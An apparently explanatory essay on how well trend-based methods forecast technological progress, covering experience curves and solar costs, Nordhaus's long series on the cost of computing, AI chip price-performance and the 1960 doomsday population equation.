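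They summarised the growth of errors as about 2.5 percent a year. This figure describes the square root of the logarithmic error, which rises by about 0.025 for each extra year of horizon, so the error itself grows faster and faster. In an example based on data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. Extending the forecast by ten years raised the likely error from a factor of two to a factor of five.

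### Why Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart

Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why the two laws so often agree. Suppose that cost falls as exp(−at) while cumulative production grows as exp(rt). Then t = ln x/r, and substituting this into Moore's law gives

C = B·x^(−a/r)

If a product's cost falls exponentially at rate a while its production grows exponentially at rate r, the product obeys both Moore's law and Wright's law, with Wright exponent w = a/r. Nagy and colleagues estimated a, r and w separately for each technology and found that w was close to a/r.

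*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) showed that cumulative production tends to look exponential even when yearly production is erratic, because one unusually good or bad year barely changes a total built up over many years. If production grows by 10 percent a year on average and its growth rate typically varies by 20 percentage points, the paper's approximation implies that the growth rate of the cumulative total varies by only about 4.5 points. When cumulative production grows steadily, knowing the total gives almost the same information as knowing the year.

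Lafond and colleagues also compared Moore's law and Wright's law on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better in their hindcasts, even though they gave it the production figures that later occurred, which no real forecaster would have had. For solar panels, the logarithm of cost had fallen by 0.121 a year while the logarithm of cumulative production had grown by 0.318. That gives an exponent of w = 0.38 in Wright's law, or a 23 percent fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production. When the researchers assumed that production would keep growing at the same rate, the two laws gave almost exactly the same forecast.

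Moore's law and Wright's law forecast different costs once the growth rate of production changes. If the growth rate of cumulative solar production halved, the cost would still fall to about 30 percent of its starting value in ten years under Moore's law, but only to about 54 percent under Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues couldn't test this difference because their database had too few products whose production had stopped growing exponentially.

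Cumulative production is also harder to measure than time, because records often begin after production does. Lafond and colleagues estimated the missing output by assuming that earlier production had grown at the same rate as recorded production. This gives odd results for products whose output grows slowly. For example, cumulative American milk production takes about a century to double, and the fitted exponent, which mostly reflects this slow growth, implies that one doubling would cut the measured cost by 83 percent.

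A government that wants to subsidise production also needs to know whether production causes costs to fall. Falling costs could instead cause production to grow, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Suppose that outside research cuts a product's cost by 5 percent a year and that experience has no effect. Demand grows by 10 percent a year for unrelated reasons and by another 5 percent because of the lower price. Production then grows by 15 percent a year, and fitting Wright's law gives w = 5/15, or 0.33. An analyst would report that each doubling of production cuts costs by 21 percent, although production had no effect on costs. The economist William Nordhaus raised this objection, and Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) set out the algebra in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*.

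American arms production in the Second World War gives better evidence about cause and effect. The government ordered tanks and aircraft because it needed them for the war, whether or not they had become cheaper. Production also rose abruptly and then fell, rather than following a smooth exponential. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) found that experience and a general trend over time reduced costs in roughly similar proportions. This is good evidence that production can lower costs, but a forecaster who attributes the whole decline to Wright's law will overestimate what a subsidy can achieve. The findings also may not apply to peacetime factories.

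### How errors grow with the forecast horizon

Nagy and colleagues drew a trend line through the earlier data and took their forecasts from the line. Solar prices had risen shortly before their last data point, so the forecast for the very next year was far below the latest price. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from the latest cost instead. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

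y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, and μ is the average yearly change in y, which is negative when costs are falling. The term n(t) is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. If K is 0.15, a typical shock moves the cost about 15 percent away from where the trend alone would have taken it that year.

Shocks accumulate in this model. Suppose a silicon shortage raises the price of solar panels by 15 percent. In the random walk, the next year's decline starts from the higher price, and every later price is 15 percent higher than it would have been unless other shocks offset the increase. A forecaster using a fixed trend line would instead expect the price to return to the line.

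The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes. This average equals the total change divided by m, so it depends only on the first and last costs in the window. The future shocks over a horizon of τ years add up to a variance of τK². The estimate of μ also contains an error, with a variance of K²/m, because it is an average of m noisy changes. The forecaster repeats this error in every year of the forecast, which multiplies it by τ and its variance by τ². Adding the two variances gives

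forecast variance ≈ K²(τ + τ²/m)

The table shows the results for K = 0.15 and m = 15. The last column expresses one standard deviation of log cost as a multiplying factor. A factor of 2 means a range from half to twice the median forecast.

| Horizon τ, in years | Future shocks, τ | Slope error, τ²/m | Standard deviation of log cost | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
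| 5 | 5 | 1.7 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.7 | 0.61 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 0.82 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 25 | 41.7 | 1.22 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 166.7 | 2.21 | 9.1 |

At short horizons, most of the variance in forecast error comes from future shocks. These partly cancel one another over time, while the effect of an error in the slope keeps growing. The two contributions are equal when the horizon is as long as the record, here 15 years. Beyond that, uncertainty about the slope contributes more, and at 50 years it accounts for over three-quarters of the variance.

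If the cost has been falling at a logarithmic rate of 0.10 a year, the median forecast after 50 years is about 1/150 of the starting cost. One standard deviation either way gives a range from 1/16 to 1/1,350. Under the model, a large fall is likely, but its size is very uncertain. Even if the model is right, the outcome should be outside this range about a third of the time.

Real errors are even larger because shocks in consecutive years tend to go in the same direction. One reason is that many of the records are yearly averages, and averaging spreads a change over two years. Farmer and Lafond modeled this correlation by writing each year's shock as v(t) + θv(t−1), where v is an independent shock and θ measures how much of the previous year's v carries over. They estimated θ at about 0.63, which nearly doubles the forecast variance at long horizons. In the example above, the factor rises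 from 1.8 to about 2.3 at ten years and from 9 to about 20 at fifty years.

### Testing the error formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested these formulas by making every forecast their data allowed, each from only six years of costs (m = 5). This produced 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years. They divided each error by the size the formula gave for that technology and horizon. If the formula is right, the rescaled errors for beer, memory chips and solar panels should all follow the same distribution. Because K is estimated from so few years, that distribution should be Student's t, which looks like a normal curve but has more extreme values.

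With θ = 0.63, the errors followed the predicted distribution closely. The 6,391 forecasts overlapped and so weren't independent tests, so the researchers simulated 10,000 artificial datasets with the same structure as their own. The simulated errors often departed from the predicted distribution by at least as much as the real ones did. Without the correlation between years, the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones, and the test strongly rejected that version.

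This is impressive for such a simple model, but the test was not fully out of sample. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the forecast errors they were trying to explain. When they estimated θ separately for each technology and averaged the results, they got about 0.25, and the test rejected that value too. The higher value may partly make up for something the model leaves out, such as slopes that change over time. Still, this one value matched the errors at nearly all horizons from 1 to 20 years, which the fitting did not guarantee.

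Longer records improved the forecasts. As the researchers increased m from 4 to 16, errors fell by roughly as much as the formula implies. In these data, including older years helped more than it hurt, even though recent years may seem more relevant. At horizons over 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast, but few of the records were long enough to test this well.

Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement in logarithms, so a product improving at 0.10 a year would have a K of about 0.10, and one improving at 0.50 would have a K of about 0.40. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship beforehand. Because of it, error ranges taken from ordinary products would be too narrow for computer hardware.

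### Solar forecasts and later prices

Farmer and Lafond used solar modules, the panels without their mountings and wiring, as an example. A watt of capacity cost $0.82 in 2013, and the price had fallen about 10 percent a year since 1980. Using 33 yearly changes, they forecast that the decline would continue, with a 5 percent chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They also compared solar with a hypothetical technology that cost a third as much in 2013 and never improved, and estimated an even chance that solar would be cheaper by 2024.

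Their formula gives a median solar module price for 2024 of about $0.27 per watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95 percent range from about $0.06 to $1.30. Chinese modules sold for about $0.10 per watt in late 2024, according to trade reports. That is 7 or 8 cents in 2013 dollars, well below the median and near the bottom of the range. This comparison overstates how far prices fell below the median forecast, because Chinese spot prices are lower than the world average and overcapacity had pushed them below many manufacturers' costs.

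Prices of whole solar farms also suggest that the median price forecast was somewhat too high. Phenomenal World (2023) reports that the cost of utility-scale solar projects fell by 70 percent in a decade. Farmer and Lafond's median forecast had module prices falling by 63 percent in ten years, and the other parts of a solar installation have usually become cheaper more slowly than modules. Still, one outcome inside such a wide range is weak support for the formula.

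Other forecasters did much worse. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams whose energy-economy models inform international climate policy. The average projected decline was 2.6 percent a year and none reached 6 percent, but costs actually fell by 15 percent a year. Over ten years, the average projection would have brought costs down to 77 percent of their original level, while the actual rate brought them down to 20 percent. Many of the modellers had assumed a minimum cost for solar, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it.

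Way and colleagues ran their own hindcasts with Wright's law for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. For the first three, most later costs fell within the 95 percent range. Electrolyser forecasts were less accurate because the record was short and volatile. Comparing these hindcasts with the energy models is a little unfair, because the hindcasts used the actual amount of equipment later installed, which the energy modellers had to predict. But a Wright's law forecast published in 2010 didn't have that advantage, and Way and colleagues found that it predicted 2020 solar costs far more accurately than any of the energy-model projections.

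Way and colleagues then used the method to compare whole energy systems. They estimated a roughly 80 percent chance that replacing fossil fuels by about 2050 would cost less than continuing to rely on them. The forecasts depend on how much equipment people install, which they set by scenario and did not try to predict. Even within their fast scenario, the 95 percent range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

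Simple trend forecasts have also underestimated how much the costs of energy technologies would fall. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made forecasts from past dates for six energy technologies and compared them with costs in 2019. The forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws were closer than those of experts, but nearly all were too high. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary from the European Union's research information service, CORDIS, reports that the median was too high for five of the six technologies and suggests that new climate policies had sped up progress. *Clean technology cost projections* and pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025) describe newer projections that are still too pessimistic about solar power and batteries.

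In Farmer and Lafond's broader sample, the long-range errors were in the opposite direction. The energy studies mostly cover technologies that became famous for getting cheaper, so their results don't justify making forecasts for other products more optimistic.

### Adding more detail to the forecast

A forecaster who knows more about a technology may not do better than one who extends a line. The failure of Nordhaus's formula is one warning of this, and a test from October 2026 is another. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) examines forecasts of whether the best available performance in some capability would advance in a given year. One model used only four facts about past advances, and another added twenty indicators describing the products on the market. Each model made 2,393 predictions over 19 test years, from 2005 to 2023. The extra indicators made the predictions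 less accurate in most years, and the model was overconfident when it gave an advance a high probability. The test was of timing rather than cost, but it shows the same risk of fitting accidents in the past data.

But simple formulas also produce errors, for example when they leave out economies of scale. Power plants often become cheaper per unit of capacity as engineers learn to build larger ones, until they approach a maximum practical size. *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects* (2025) concludes that a formula based on cumulative production alone can underestimate the fall in cost while plants are growing and overestimate it once they are near that maximum. A slope fitted to a good record from the growth period would then be misleadingly steep.

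The forecaster also has to decide whose experience counts, since a Chinese factory may learn from electrolysers built in Europe or only from its own. Another choice is whether to assume that installation gets cheaper at the same rate as the equipment. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that different reasonable choices of this sort give materially different cost forecasts for electrolysis, even with the same assumed learning rate.

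New technologies may have no cost record to extrapolate. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method Sievert and colleagues tried in 2024. They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation has to be customised, then took a range of learning rates from older technologies with similar ratings. For wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. This is encouraging, but overlap is a lenient test because a wide enough range will overlap with almost anything.

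### Products that never became cheaper

Most products don't have falling cost curves. Way and colleagues show that most prices in a large set of American manufactured goods changed by close to zero after inflation from 1958 to 2011. Only a few, such as those of computer electronics, fell by as much as 16 percent a year. Coal costs about what it did in 1890. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive over the period Farmer and Lafond plotted. A watt of solar capacity, by contrast, became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013.

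The method extends each technology's own trend and doesn't assume that costs will fall, so a flat record gives a flat forecast. There is often a reason why costs stay flat. Mining technology has improved enormously, but companies use up the easiest deposits first, and the two effects have roughly cancelled out. Way and colleagues therefore used a different model for coal, oil and gas, in which prices drift back toward a long-run average.

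This reply is right about the forecasts, but the tests covered only technologies that had improved. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose improvement wasn't statistically significant, including nuclear power, crude oil and maize. They applied this filter to the complete records, which a forecaster at the earlier dates would not have had. Someone looking at six promising years of data in 1970 couldn't have known whether the technology would pass, so the measured errors are probably smaller than that person should have expected.

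Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the database is not a representative sample of technologies, because it comes from examples in the literature on learning curves. A product that manufacturers abandoned after three years leaves only a short record, which researchers have less reason to collect. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis many times with a random half of the technologies removed and found much the same pattern of errors. This rules out a few unusual products as the cause of the result, but it doesn't test whether the pattern holds for products that were never in the database.

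Chemicals also make up a large part of the sample, and most of their records come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. These records end just before the 1973 oil shock, which greatly raised the cost of raw materials for plastics and many other chemicals. The tests therefore support the fairly narrow claim that a product that has been getting cheaper for many years will probably keep getting cheaper for another decade or two, with errors of roughly the size the formula gives. They offer much less support for the claim that a young technology will start getting cheaper.

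### When a trend breaks

Trends also change direction. Farmer and Lafond did not model structural breaks, but several of their records contain them, so the forecast errors they measured include the effects of breaks. Solar prices, for example, rose for some years in the 2000s before falling again, which widened the range of their solar forecast. They argue that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That is a fair conclusion for breaks like those in the sample and for horizons of up to 20 years. The data can't show how often a trend breaks over 50 years, because hardly any of the records are that long.

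Processor clock speeds, which stalled after 2004, show how badly the formula can do. Clock speed isn't a cost and wasn't in the test, but a forecaster could have applied the method to it in 2004, using the K typical of technologies improving at its earlier rate. By 2024 the actual speed was almost three standard deviations below the forecast. The formula put the chance of a shortfall that large at about 1 in 400. Engineers in 2004 already knew why speeds couldn't keep rising, and that knowledge would have improved the forecast far more than another thirty years of data.

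## Computing power across successive technologies

The record of calculations per dollar continued after clock speeds, one source of its growth, stalled in 2004, and it can be extended back to long before the chip. A spliced series joins data from successive technologies, all measured in the same unit. The best-known example tracks computations per second per dollar from clerks doing sums by hand through mechanical calculators, relays (electromagnetic switches), vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

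### How Moravec, Kurzweil and Nordhaus built the series

The roboticist Hans Moravec wanted to know when computers would match the human brain. His first chart, which he made in 1974 and describes in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, tracked the price of a transistor as it fell from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. He later rated whole machines in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he estimated that the human retina does the work of a 1,000-MIPS computer and that the whole brain, which is 100,000 times larger, is equivalent to 100 million MIPS. He predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s.

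Grace (2015) checked the hardware part of this forecast. Moravec's 1997 chart implied that a billion arithmetic operations per second would cost about $1 in 2015, and Grace estimated the actual price at $3, an error of less than two doublings after 18 years. The comparison with the brain is much less certain, because it scales up one estimate for the retina.

Kurzweil's chart has 49 machines, which he called "famous computing devices" in *The future of accelerating intelligence* (2002). *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) uses a broader sample of 253 devices and documents its method in much more detail. Nordhaus defined one unit of computing power as the speed of a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers by hand and 80 seconds to multiply them.

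No single test works for both a clerk and a modern computer, so Nordhaus joined several together. He used addition time for the earliest machines and standard test programs for recent ones. Between them he relied partly on a formula of Moravec's:

power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2)/((7·add time + multiply time)/8)

The numerator is an estimate of how many bits of information each operation handles. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. Speed affects the result most, because halving the addition and multiplication times doubles it, while doubling the memory adds only one bit to the numerator.

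Nordhaus calculated cost by adding operating expenses to the yearly cost of owning the machine. He assumed 10 percent interest after inflation, 10 percent depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year. Depreciation of 10 percent is low for a modern computer. Raising it to 35 percent would slightly more than double the cost of owning one, but this hardly matters in a series where costs fall by a factor of trillions.

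### The break around 1944

Between 1850 and 2006, computing became about 7 trillion times cheaper relative to general prices. Nearly all the fall in cost came after the Second World War. Nordhaus fitted a line to the logarithm of cost and let its slope change every ten years from 1945. The halving times below are calculated from his slopes.

| Period | Yearly fall in log cost | Time for cost to halve |
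|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.006 | about 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 0.451 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 0.425 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 0.363 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 0.216 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.743 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 0.608 | 1.1 years |

The slope before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Burroughs company reported in 1909 that a clerk using its adding machine worked six times as fast as one without it, but such machines improved slowly afterwards. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a champion abacus user beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in four of five events.

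A statistical test put the most likely date of the break at 1944, although neighbouring years remain possible. Nordhaus connects the break with the change from mechanical calculators to the direct ancestors of modern computers. Steve Jurvetson, a technology investor, argues in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) that depressions and world wars made no meaningful difference to the long-term trend. His claim is hard to reconcile with a break during a world war, when armies were paying for some of the first electronic computers.

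### Problems of splicing

Machines from different periods did different tasks. Many early calculators couldn't multiply, so Nordhaus assumed that their users multiplied by repeated addition. The tabulating machine used for the 1890 US census could do little more than count. An ideal index would weight each task by its economic importance, but nobody recorded how much of each task people did. Nordhaus thinks his index probably understates progress, because people in 1900 couldn't have bought many of today's computing tasks at any price.

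Modern test programs also give different results. Nordhaus compared two of them on the same 30 personal computers, all from one 11-month period, and found that performance per dollar rose 38 percent a year on one and 24 percent on the other. From 1992 to 2002, his own index grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.62 a year, while a series spliced together from one magazine's tests grew at 0.52, a difference that compounds to a factor of 2.7 over ten years.

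To see whether such errors had accumulated across the whole series, he ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a 2000s computer and compared its speed directly with hand calculation. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion times in the spliced index. This is good evidence that the splices didn't distort the long-run trend in arithmetic speed, but the comparison can't test the weight given to newer tasks.

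Correcting for inflation over a century and a half is difficult because most of the products people buy have changed. Nordhaus therefore also measured the cost of computing relative to wages, and found that it fell by a factor of 73 trillion. This is ten times the fall in inflation-adjusted cost, but the average logarithmic rate of decline is only slightly higher, at 0.206 a year instead of 0.191.

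The analyst also has to choose which machines represent each period. A supercomputer on sale in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a personal computer of 2004. Nordhaus's typical machine of the 1980s had half as much memory as his typical machine of the 1970s, probably because small personal computers had entered the sample. Fewer than a thousand mechanical calculators existed in the 1870s, so a clerk represents that decade instead of a machine.

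Simple mistakes can cause larger errors than any of these problems. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, the vertical axis of a chart in Nordhaus's 2001 version appears to be wrong by about seven orders of magnitude. An error like this doesn't affect the growth rate, because it moves every point on a logarithmic axis by the same distance. But it would ruin a forecast of when a computer as powerful as the brain will cost $1,000.

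Nordhaus had price and performance data that he considered reasonably reliable for only 12 of his 32 pre-1940 technologies, and estimates for the same early machine could differ by a factor of three. These errors are too small to explain the break, since even a tenfold error between 1850 and 1945 would change the yearly rate by only about 0.024, while the rate rose by 0.445 at the break. The exact rate before 1945 is much less certain than the existence of the break.

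### Faster than exponential growth

On a semi-log plot, the full record bends upward. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether this could be chance. They used six series for computing, data storage and data transmission, five of which began in the nineteenth century, and kept only the machines that set a new record. They then fitted a curve that includes the exponential as a special case:

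y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here α and β set the starting level and the speed of growth. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks steadily until the curve reaches a singularity date. In all six series, the estimate of λ was negative and the researchers could reject a simple exponential.

The data didn't establish what should replace the single exponential. Two exponentials joined at a break fitted about as well as the hyperbola, and Kurzweil's double exponential was close behind. These three curves are close together over the period with data but very far apart a few decades later. The singularity dates were also too uncertain to mean much.

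This makes it risky to extend a 50-year slope. Someone in 1945 who extended Nordhaus's earlier slope by 50 years would have expected the cost of computing to fall by about a quarter. By his estimates, it fell by a factor of 3.5 billion. Someone in 2006 who extended the slope of the previous 50 years, when computing per dollar doubled about every 1.5 years, would have expected a 1,200-fold improvement by 2021. The trend for graphics processors (GPUs) over those 15 years was about a 70-fold improvement. The two series measure performance differently, so the size of this error is uncertain, but the forecast would have been too high. A forecaster who assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking would have overestimated by even more.

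### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Kurzweil explains the long record as a chain of S-curves. As a technology approaches its limits, a replacement becomes more valuable, so researchers put more effort into finding one. In the 1950s, for example, engineers were running out of ways to shrink vacuum tubes, and transistors took over. The envelope, the curve traced by the best technology available at each date, can then keep rising exponentially or faster.

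The *Singularity is Near Appendix* puts the acceleration into equations. In simplified form, let V be computing power per unit of cost, W the knowledge of how to design computers and N the resources that people devote to computing:

V = aW and dW/dt = bNV

Here a and b are constants. Knowledge grows at a rate of abN, so it grows exponentially if N is constant. If N grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, and knowledge grows double-exponentially. In this model, progress speeds up only if spending keeps rising.

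The early record doesn't fit the chain well. Electromechanical calculators followed mechanical ones before 1940, yet the envelope stayed almost flat. From 1945 to 1985, computers moved from tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, while the time it took for cost to halve grew from 1.5 to 3.2 years. The change from one decade to the next is usually within the margin of error, and Nordhaus couldn't explain the slowdown. Even so, new technologies didn't guarantee a steady or rising rate of improvement. The enormous improvement after 1985 came from better microprocessors, a technology that already existed.

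It is also unclear what would refute the theory, because supporters can call any slowdown a pause between technologies. A fair test would fix in advance the measure, the slowest acceptable doubling time and the longest permitted pause. If the claim is that doubling times keep shrinking, Nordhaus's series already counts against it, because its fastest decade ended in 1995. The record is much more favourable to the weaker claim that computing keeps getting cheaper exponentially at some rate.

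Hindsight makes the successors look more inevitable than they were. In 1975, nobody knew which candidate would succeed. IBM spent years on superconducting switches and gave up in 1983. The supercomputer designer Seymour Cray chose gallium arsenide chips, and his company went bankrupt in 1995. These failures aren't evidence against the envelope, which requires only one successful technology at a time.

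Kurzweil's five technologies also give only four changes from one to the next. If these were a fair sample, a standard rule for estimating probabilities from few cases (add one success and one failure) would give a fifth change a 5 in 6 chance of success. But the sample is biased towards success, since people study computing partly because its growth continued. Kurzweil's candidate for the next technology was three-dimensional computing. Manufacturers stack memory in layers, but stacked logic transistors were still years from mass production in 2026.

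Aircraft speed records followed a similar envelope, but then stopped rising. The first official world record, in 1906, was 41 kilometres per hour. Designers improved the piston engine and then replaced it with the jet, and in 1976 an American SR-71 reached 3,530. Over those 70 years, the record doubled about every 11 years, through the change of engine. If the trend had continued, the record in 2026 would be about 84,000 kilometres per hour, twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. Instead, the SR-71 still holds the record for a crewed jet. Airliners fly at about the same speed as in 1960, because flying faster uses much more fuel and few passengers would pay for it.

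Kurzweil's best reply is that computing is very far from its physical limits. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100 AI chip uses roughly 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for an operation on 8-bit numbers, about 120 million times as much. Even if each operation had to erase a thousand bits, engineers could in principle make it about 100,000 times more efficient, which is 17 doublings. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might allow more. The human brain also shows that very complex processing is possible on about 20 watts.

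This is a strong argument that computing won't necessarily stop getting cheaper when transistors stop shrinking. But being far from a limit doesn't mean there is a way to approach it. The SR-71 flew at less than a 300,000th of the speed of light, but that didn't make faster aircraft practical or worth buying.

### AI chips and the pace since transistor scaling slowed

Ordinary processors have improved more slowly since Nordhaus's series ended. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), Coyle and Hampton extended his approach to 2022 and found that processor performance had risen about 100-fold since 2000, doubling roughly every three and a half years. Growth in the speed of a single task slowed after about 2005, but the number of tasks a processor could finish in a given time kept growing at its earlier rate until about 2015, because processors had more cores working in parallel.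 These dates are approximate, since the regression allowed the slope to change only in 2005 and 2015. The journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), dates the slowdown in cost declines to 2010.

Much of the growth in computing power moved to GPUs, which do many simple calculations at once. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, covers 470 models released between 2006 and 2021. Their performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. The doubling time was 2.1 years for 26 models that AI researchers commonly used, and 3.0 years for the models with the best performance per dollar each month.

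A newer series, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them. The ratio rose by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (90 percent range: 1.4 to 2.3).

| Series | Period | Doubling time of computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, computers | 1945–1980 | 1.9 years |
| Nordhaus, computers | 1980–2006 | 1.1 years |
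| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

AI chips have therefore improved about as fast as computers did between 1945 and 1980, and more slowly than computers did between 1980 and 2006. The recent estimate rests on only 12 quarters of data and, in effect, on buyers' switch to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Performance per dollar grew by just 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then about doubled in a year as they switched. But over a longer period the rate is the same. Nvidia's 2025 GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its 2016 P100, which is also a doubling every 1.7 years. So the pace of improvement in AI chips has held up well despite the slowdown in transistor scaling.

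How much of the earlier pace has continued depends on the unit used to measure computing performance. Neural networks can work with imprecise arithmetic, so chip designers gained speed by using shorter numbers. Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 can do 16 times as many 16-bit matrix operations per second as ordinary 32-bit operations. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit performance and warns that this may understate the speed of modern AI training. Epoch AI's newer series multiplies each operation by its number of bits, so a 16-bit operation counts half as much as a 32-bit one. A climate scientist who needs more precise arithmetic would see much less improvement than either the A100's matrix speed or the newer series suggests.

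Profit margins affect the result too. In the third quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 18 times as much performance per dollar as the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China under American export restrictions. At the recent growth rate, that gap equals about seven years of progress. But Epoch AI uses what Google pays to have its chips made and the price Nvidia charges its customers, so part of the gap is Nvidia's profit.

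These sales also allow a rough check of Kurzweil's equations. Quarterly spending in Epoch AI's data rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. If the growth rate were proportional to spending, it should have risen many times over, but it remained below the rate of the 1990s. This doesn't support the claim that more money brings proportionally faster progress. It doesn't refute the model either, because research may take years to produce results and AI chips are only part of all spending on computing.

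Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still gives a doubling time of 1.7 years, but its sales data end in 2025. Server prices have since begun to rise. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, attributes the increase to memory costs and reports that it will begin early in 2027. Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, describes manufacturers raising prices months after customers had signed contracts. If performance stayed the same, a 15 percent rise would cancel about four months of progress at the recent rate, and a 45 percent rise about eleven. Epoch AI's series would not capture most of these increases because it covers the price of the chip, not the whole server.

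The unit may soon change again. The speed of a large AI model often depends on how fast data moves between memory and chips, which a count of arithmetic operations does not measure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (2026) lists a new index that includes memory and communication. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include the growing number of chips, so the difference between them, a factor of about 1.8, comes from the change of unit alone.

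## World population and output over millennia

World population over thousands of years is a reconstructed series. Scholars estimated its early values long afterwards from indirect evidence, such as some Chinese and Roman censuses and rough ideas of how many people a given kind of farming could feed. The early figures in Nordhaus's computing series are also rough, but most of them describe machines that people used and could time. Several authors have fitted population series of this kind with curves that become infinite within a few decades.

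### The doomsday equation

The best-known of these curves comes from Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian American physicist, and two colleagues at the University of Illinois. For *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), they gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. A least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

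where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost the simple hyperbola. The estimates typically differed from the curve by 7 percent.

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded, which leads to a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. They can form coalitions until humanity acts almost like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may be better at reducing hazards and raising living standards. The growth rate should then rise with the population:

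(1/N)·dN/dt = a·N^1.01

Here a is a constant. A population twice as large grows about twice as fast in percentage terms.

The paper also claims that earlier rulers could have used the formula to predict the singularity date from the population figures of their time, Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Each error is roughly 15 to 25 percent of the time that then remained. Von Foerster and colleagues thought they could predict the date to within about ten years, because they had to extend the record by only 4 percent. The 4 percent figure is misleading because a hyperbola doubles infinitely many times in that last stretch, compared with about five times in the preceding two thousand years.

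### What happened by November 2026

The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years the forecast was close but slightly too low. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. The formula's prediction overtook the actual population soon afterwards. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says the forecast began to fail in about 1993.

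The growth rate broke from the formula's rising trend about 25 years before the population itself fell below the curve. It peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, according to an essay that the American researcher David Roodman wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The formula implies a rate of 1.7 percent for that year and 3.0 percent for 1994, when the actual rate was about 1.5 percent.

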